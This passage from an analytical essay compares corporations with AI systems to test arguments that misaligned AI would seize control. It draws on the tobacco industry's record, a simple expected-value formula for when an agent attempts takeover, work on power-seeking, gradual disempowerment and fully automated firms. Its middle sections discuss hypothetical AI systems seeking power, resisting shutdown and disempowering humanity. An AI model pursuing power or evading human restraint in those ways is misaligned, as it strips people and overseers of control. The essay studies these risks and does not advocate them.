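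Whether the pace keeps rising matters more than the doubling itself. If it doubles once and stays there, ten years of progress take five, which is dramatic but not an explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Experts disagree about whether it will compound. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe some observers who expect full automation of AI research and rapid acceleration, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one reason for caution. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If eight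 times as much code comes with only about twice the progress, writing code was only part of what held research back.

METR measured how fast models improve, not whether they can outdo human organisations. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low. Using this evidence to separate AI from corporations is also awkward because Anthropic is a corporation. It cannot redesign its employees' brains, but it designs the systems that now do much of its work, so the limits in Arbital's list apply to it less each year. The contrast between corporations and AI is clearest for companies that don't use AI, which are becoming rare.

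Mathematics offers more direct evidence about whether AI can outdo human organisations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for about ninety years. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, and a computer can check it. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, as many as one person would work in about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster dispute where the method came from.

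This is very nearly Grace's problem of difficulty 10, and no company or university had solved it. It also shows that someone can assemble an organisation of thousands of AI workers for a few days, whereas a company would need years to recruit and train as many mathematicians. But 10,000 agents working in parallel are a collective intelligence, like a corporation, and the diminishing returns in the table apply to them too. In the same model, the best of 10,000 ideas would score about 177, only 12 points more than the best of 1,000. Mathematics also suits such a group unusually well, because a proof checker can verify a correct proof that no person would have thought promising, while business and political strategy have no such checker.

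The proof also doesn't settle Grace's question about AI's share of the world's thinking. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do very little compared with the world's scientists, although OpenAI could presumably run them again on something else. Grace's question also covers what the thinking is for, since only thinking that AI systems direct at their own goals could help them take power. These agents were working on the problem that OpenAI had given them.

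## The reply that corporations are restrained by people

Someone who doubts that AI will soon outgrow humanity can still distinguish it from corporations, because a corporation can do nothing without people, while an AI system might not need them. People restrain a corporation in three ways. Employees have their own values and may refuse to carry out a plan. Directors and managers can go to prison or lose their reputations. And companies need workers, customers and governments, so their owners have nothing to gain from a world without people.

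### Conscience, punishment and need

Arbital uses tobacco companies to illustrate how conscience can restrain companies. Some of them have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but the people in them might still balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. A board could conceivably talk itself into such a plan, but companies hardly ever act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once. This is a good reason to expect that no company will deliberately exterminate humanity, but a much weaker reason to expect employees to object when the victims are strangers.

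Punishment works because a crime that benefits a company can still leave the people who commit it worse off. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the benefit would go to others, while the people who arranged the murder took the legal risk. This restraint works best when the harm is quick and easy to trace. In 2015 an American court sentenced Stewart Parnell, the former head of Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping contaminated food, after a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. But the sentence came years after the deaths, and the threat of prison doesn't deter people who expect to escape it.

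A company's need for people guarantees even less, because it only needs enough of them to keep working and paying. Slave plantations needed their workers and still brutalised them. According to a study that Philip Morris commissioned, which became public in 2001, smoking brought the Czech state a net gain of about $147 million in 1999, partly because smokers who die early cost less in pensions and care. The company apologised. It needed its customers, but it could still profit from a product that killed many of them.

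### The tobacco companies

In December 1953, soon after an experiment showed that cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at a New York hotel to plan a response. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They then publicly disputed for four decades that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote privately in 1963 that the company was in the business of "selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

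Thousands of people with ordinary consciences worked for the tobacco companies, and nearly all of them went along. The harm took decades to appear, and no employee could connect their own work to a particular death. Many employees smoked too, so even fear for their own lives did little to stop them. When Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, the company kept him from publishing the result and closed his laboratory in 1984.

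Conscience did eventually matter, but only because people outside the companies could act on it. In the 1990s a paralegal leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents, and the company's former head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, testified against the industry. State governments were already suing to recover the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards, and close their lobbying institute. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

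The punishment fell almost entirely on the companies rather than on individuals. Seven chief executives had sworn to Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but charged none of them.

Smoking among American adults fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to 24 per cent in 1998 and about 11 per cent in 2023. Most of that fall came before the 1998 settlement, so health warnings, advertising bans and taxes account for much of it. Even so, smoking killed about twenty million Americans between 1964 and 2014. The settlement gave the states a reason to protect the industry, because the payments they receive depend on cigarette sales. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris in 2003 to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict, many states asked the court to reduce the bond.

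This record supports the reply about extinction, but the restraints took 45 years to produce a settlement. Outsiders could act that slowly and still succeed because the companies kept selling much the same product and could still be sued. They might not have that long with an AI system that grew more capable every few months.

Some of these restraints might also apply to AI systems. People can't imprison an AI system, but they can shut it down or refuse to use it. Grace argues that moderately superhuman systems would get most of their power from dealing with society, and that people might deny them property, votes and positions of authority. The systems' earnings would probably go to their owners. Grace also points out that particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interests, and thinks incentives would lead some misaligned AIs to do the same, though probably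 fewer as they became more capable.

### Whether different goals lead to seizing control

Both versions of the basic argument assume that a powerful system whose goals differ from ours will have reason to take control. If that assumption is false, the argument fails for corporations and AI alike, and nobody needs to find a difference between them.

Grace doubts that taking over the universe is worthwhile for almost any human goal, because it would be so difficult and take so many resources. For example, Grace would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help a little, but the effort required makes the idea laughable. Many goals are also too short-term for conquest to be useful. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

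The usual answer is that taking over would be far easier for an AI. Grace agrees that it would probably be easier, but asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan became the best one. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that pursuing its goals in the ordinary way is worth 1 to an agent, and that a failed attempt to seize control is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt succeeds, *V* the value of control to the agent, and *D* how bad the agent considers the disempowerment of humanity. The attempt is worthwhile only if

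*p*(*V* − *D*) > 1.

For someone looking for romance, *V* is barely more than 1 and *p* is practically zero. For a paperclip maximizer, *V* could be enormous and *D* is zero, so even a one-in-a-million chance of success might justify attempting conquest. Greater capability raises *p*, so the usual answer has some merit, but it can't make conquest worthwhile for an agent that has modest goals or would hate the result.

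Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on *D* in this calculation. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, and an agent that does pursue power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would hardly lead it to disempower humanity. The argument works only if AI systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighs everything.

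Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that gaining power helps achieve most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021, roughly, that keeping more options open is the best choice under most ways of assigning rewards. For example, suppose a patient agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any of nine other states. If we assign ten different rewards to the ten states at random, staying on is better nine times out of ten.

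Thorstad objects that this tells us little about any real agent, because training does not assign values at random. Someone who is glad to help an old lady across the street was never likely to end up preferring to rob her, however many ways of harming her we could list. The counting also proves too much. If we replaced the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of ninety states, where the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave, the same reasoning would imply that most agents would choose to go there. Even an agent that wants to avoid shutdown may not want to disempower anyone.

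Thorstad is less convincing about the values AI systems will actually have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had imagined a superintelligence that cures cancer as fast as possible by giving everyone tumours for its experiments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which rejected it for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what people value, but an agent can understand that without caring enough about it. Tobacco executives, for example, deceived customers about a deadly product even though they could have explained why that was wrong.

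A defender of the basic argument can also point out that many developers will build many systems, and that one sufficiently capable system with a low *D* might be enough. This is the best answer to both critics, but it replaces the claim that most goals are deadly with the claim that some system will probably have a deadly goal and that nothing else will stop that system.

How corporations behave can't settle this dispute. Their employees care somewhat about human life, and stronger organisations leave them almost no chance of taking over, so both sides would expect them to behave well. The East India Company did take control in places where it had the means.

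### Companies that stop needing people

If companies are safe because they need people, they become less safe as they replace people with AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this worry to economies, cultures and states in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also serve people because they need people to function. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn the money to pay for it.

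States have similar reasons to look after their citizens. Governments that needed taxpayers, educated workers and willing soldiers had a motive to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken these restraints without any system trying to take power. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. As its competitors grow richer, they can influence law and culture in their favour, as the tobacco industry did. If the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, citizens come to rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. People might at first grow richer while losing influence, but eventually they might be unable to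 afford land, energy or food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online. It accepts that wages will disappear, but points out that the income will go to the people who own the companies. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. The likely result is that a few people become very powerful, rather than that all of humanity loses power. It is hard to see why the few people running the leading states and AI companies would compete until they all lost control, especially if honest AI advisers warned them. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

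This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring about corporations. If a company had a few human owners and no human staff, the owners would still object to human extinction, but there would be no employees to object to harming everyone else. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the notes, also denies that the danger depends on misalignment, if an aligned system is one that does roughly what its developer wants and approves of. A company could fill every post with AI systems aligned in this sense and still harm the public, because the systems would be doing what they were built to do.

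Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the different criticism that people will fight back. Gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback, such as this resistance, that would slow it. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Skilled workers threatened by AI may be better at organising than the Luddites were. But a strike only works while the employer needs the strikers. The examples are therefore good evidence that people will resist early, but weaker evidence that resistance would still succeed after AI had replaced most workers.

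### Firms made of AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay from January 2025, describes how a company might work if every worker and manager were an AI. It could make a million copies of its best engineer, or copy a whole successful team. Copies of the chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every product themselves. A central model could absorb what all the copies had learnt. Instructions would no longer lose information at every level of management, and a company could reliably reproduce itself, which human companies have never managed. Firms would probably grow much larger, although they would still need profits and losses to judge whether their plans worked.

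Dwarkesh Patel is 25 per cent confident that this is roughly right. He also identifies a problem for anyone who relies on human ownership as a restraint. Employees would no longer pursue their own interests at the company's expense, but the AI executives would know everything about the business while outside shareholders would know almost nothing. The shareholders would keep their legal rights but might be unable to tell whether the company was serving them.

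Replacement has not gone nearly that far, but it is moving quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional eleven and a half hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for the model of that name.

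That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of all jobs, because the index leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge. It also counts a $200 project as much as a $10,000 one. Replacing freelancers removes little of the restraint that employees provide, since a freelancer who designs a logo seldom learns a company's secrets. The restraint weakens most when AI takes over jobs like Wigand's, who knew what Brown & Williamson was hiding because he ran its research.

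However, AI workers need not be less scrupulous than human ones. If the models cared about people, they too would balk at a plan to kill everyone. A firm built from them would then resemble a human corporation more closely than a paperclip maximizer does, which would strengthen the comparison with corporations. Such a firm could still do harm that none of its members intended. For example, a gym's managers might reward staff for shorter phone calls and fewer cancellations. After enough small adjustments to the phone menu, members can hardly find out how to cancel, although nobody meant to trap them. A firm of well-meaning AIs could go wrong in the same way, and it would happen faster.

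A workforce of AI copies would also lack the variety of a human one. Tobacco companies employed thousands of people who kept quiet, but the few who spoke out were enough to expose them. A million copies of one model would tend to judge a plan the same way, so if one copy saw nothing wrong with it, the others probably wouldn't either.
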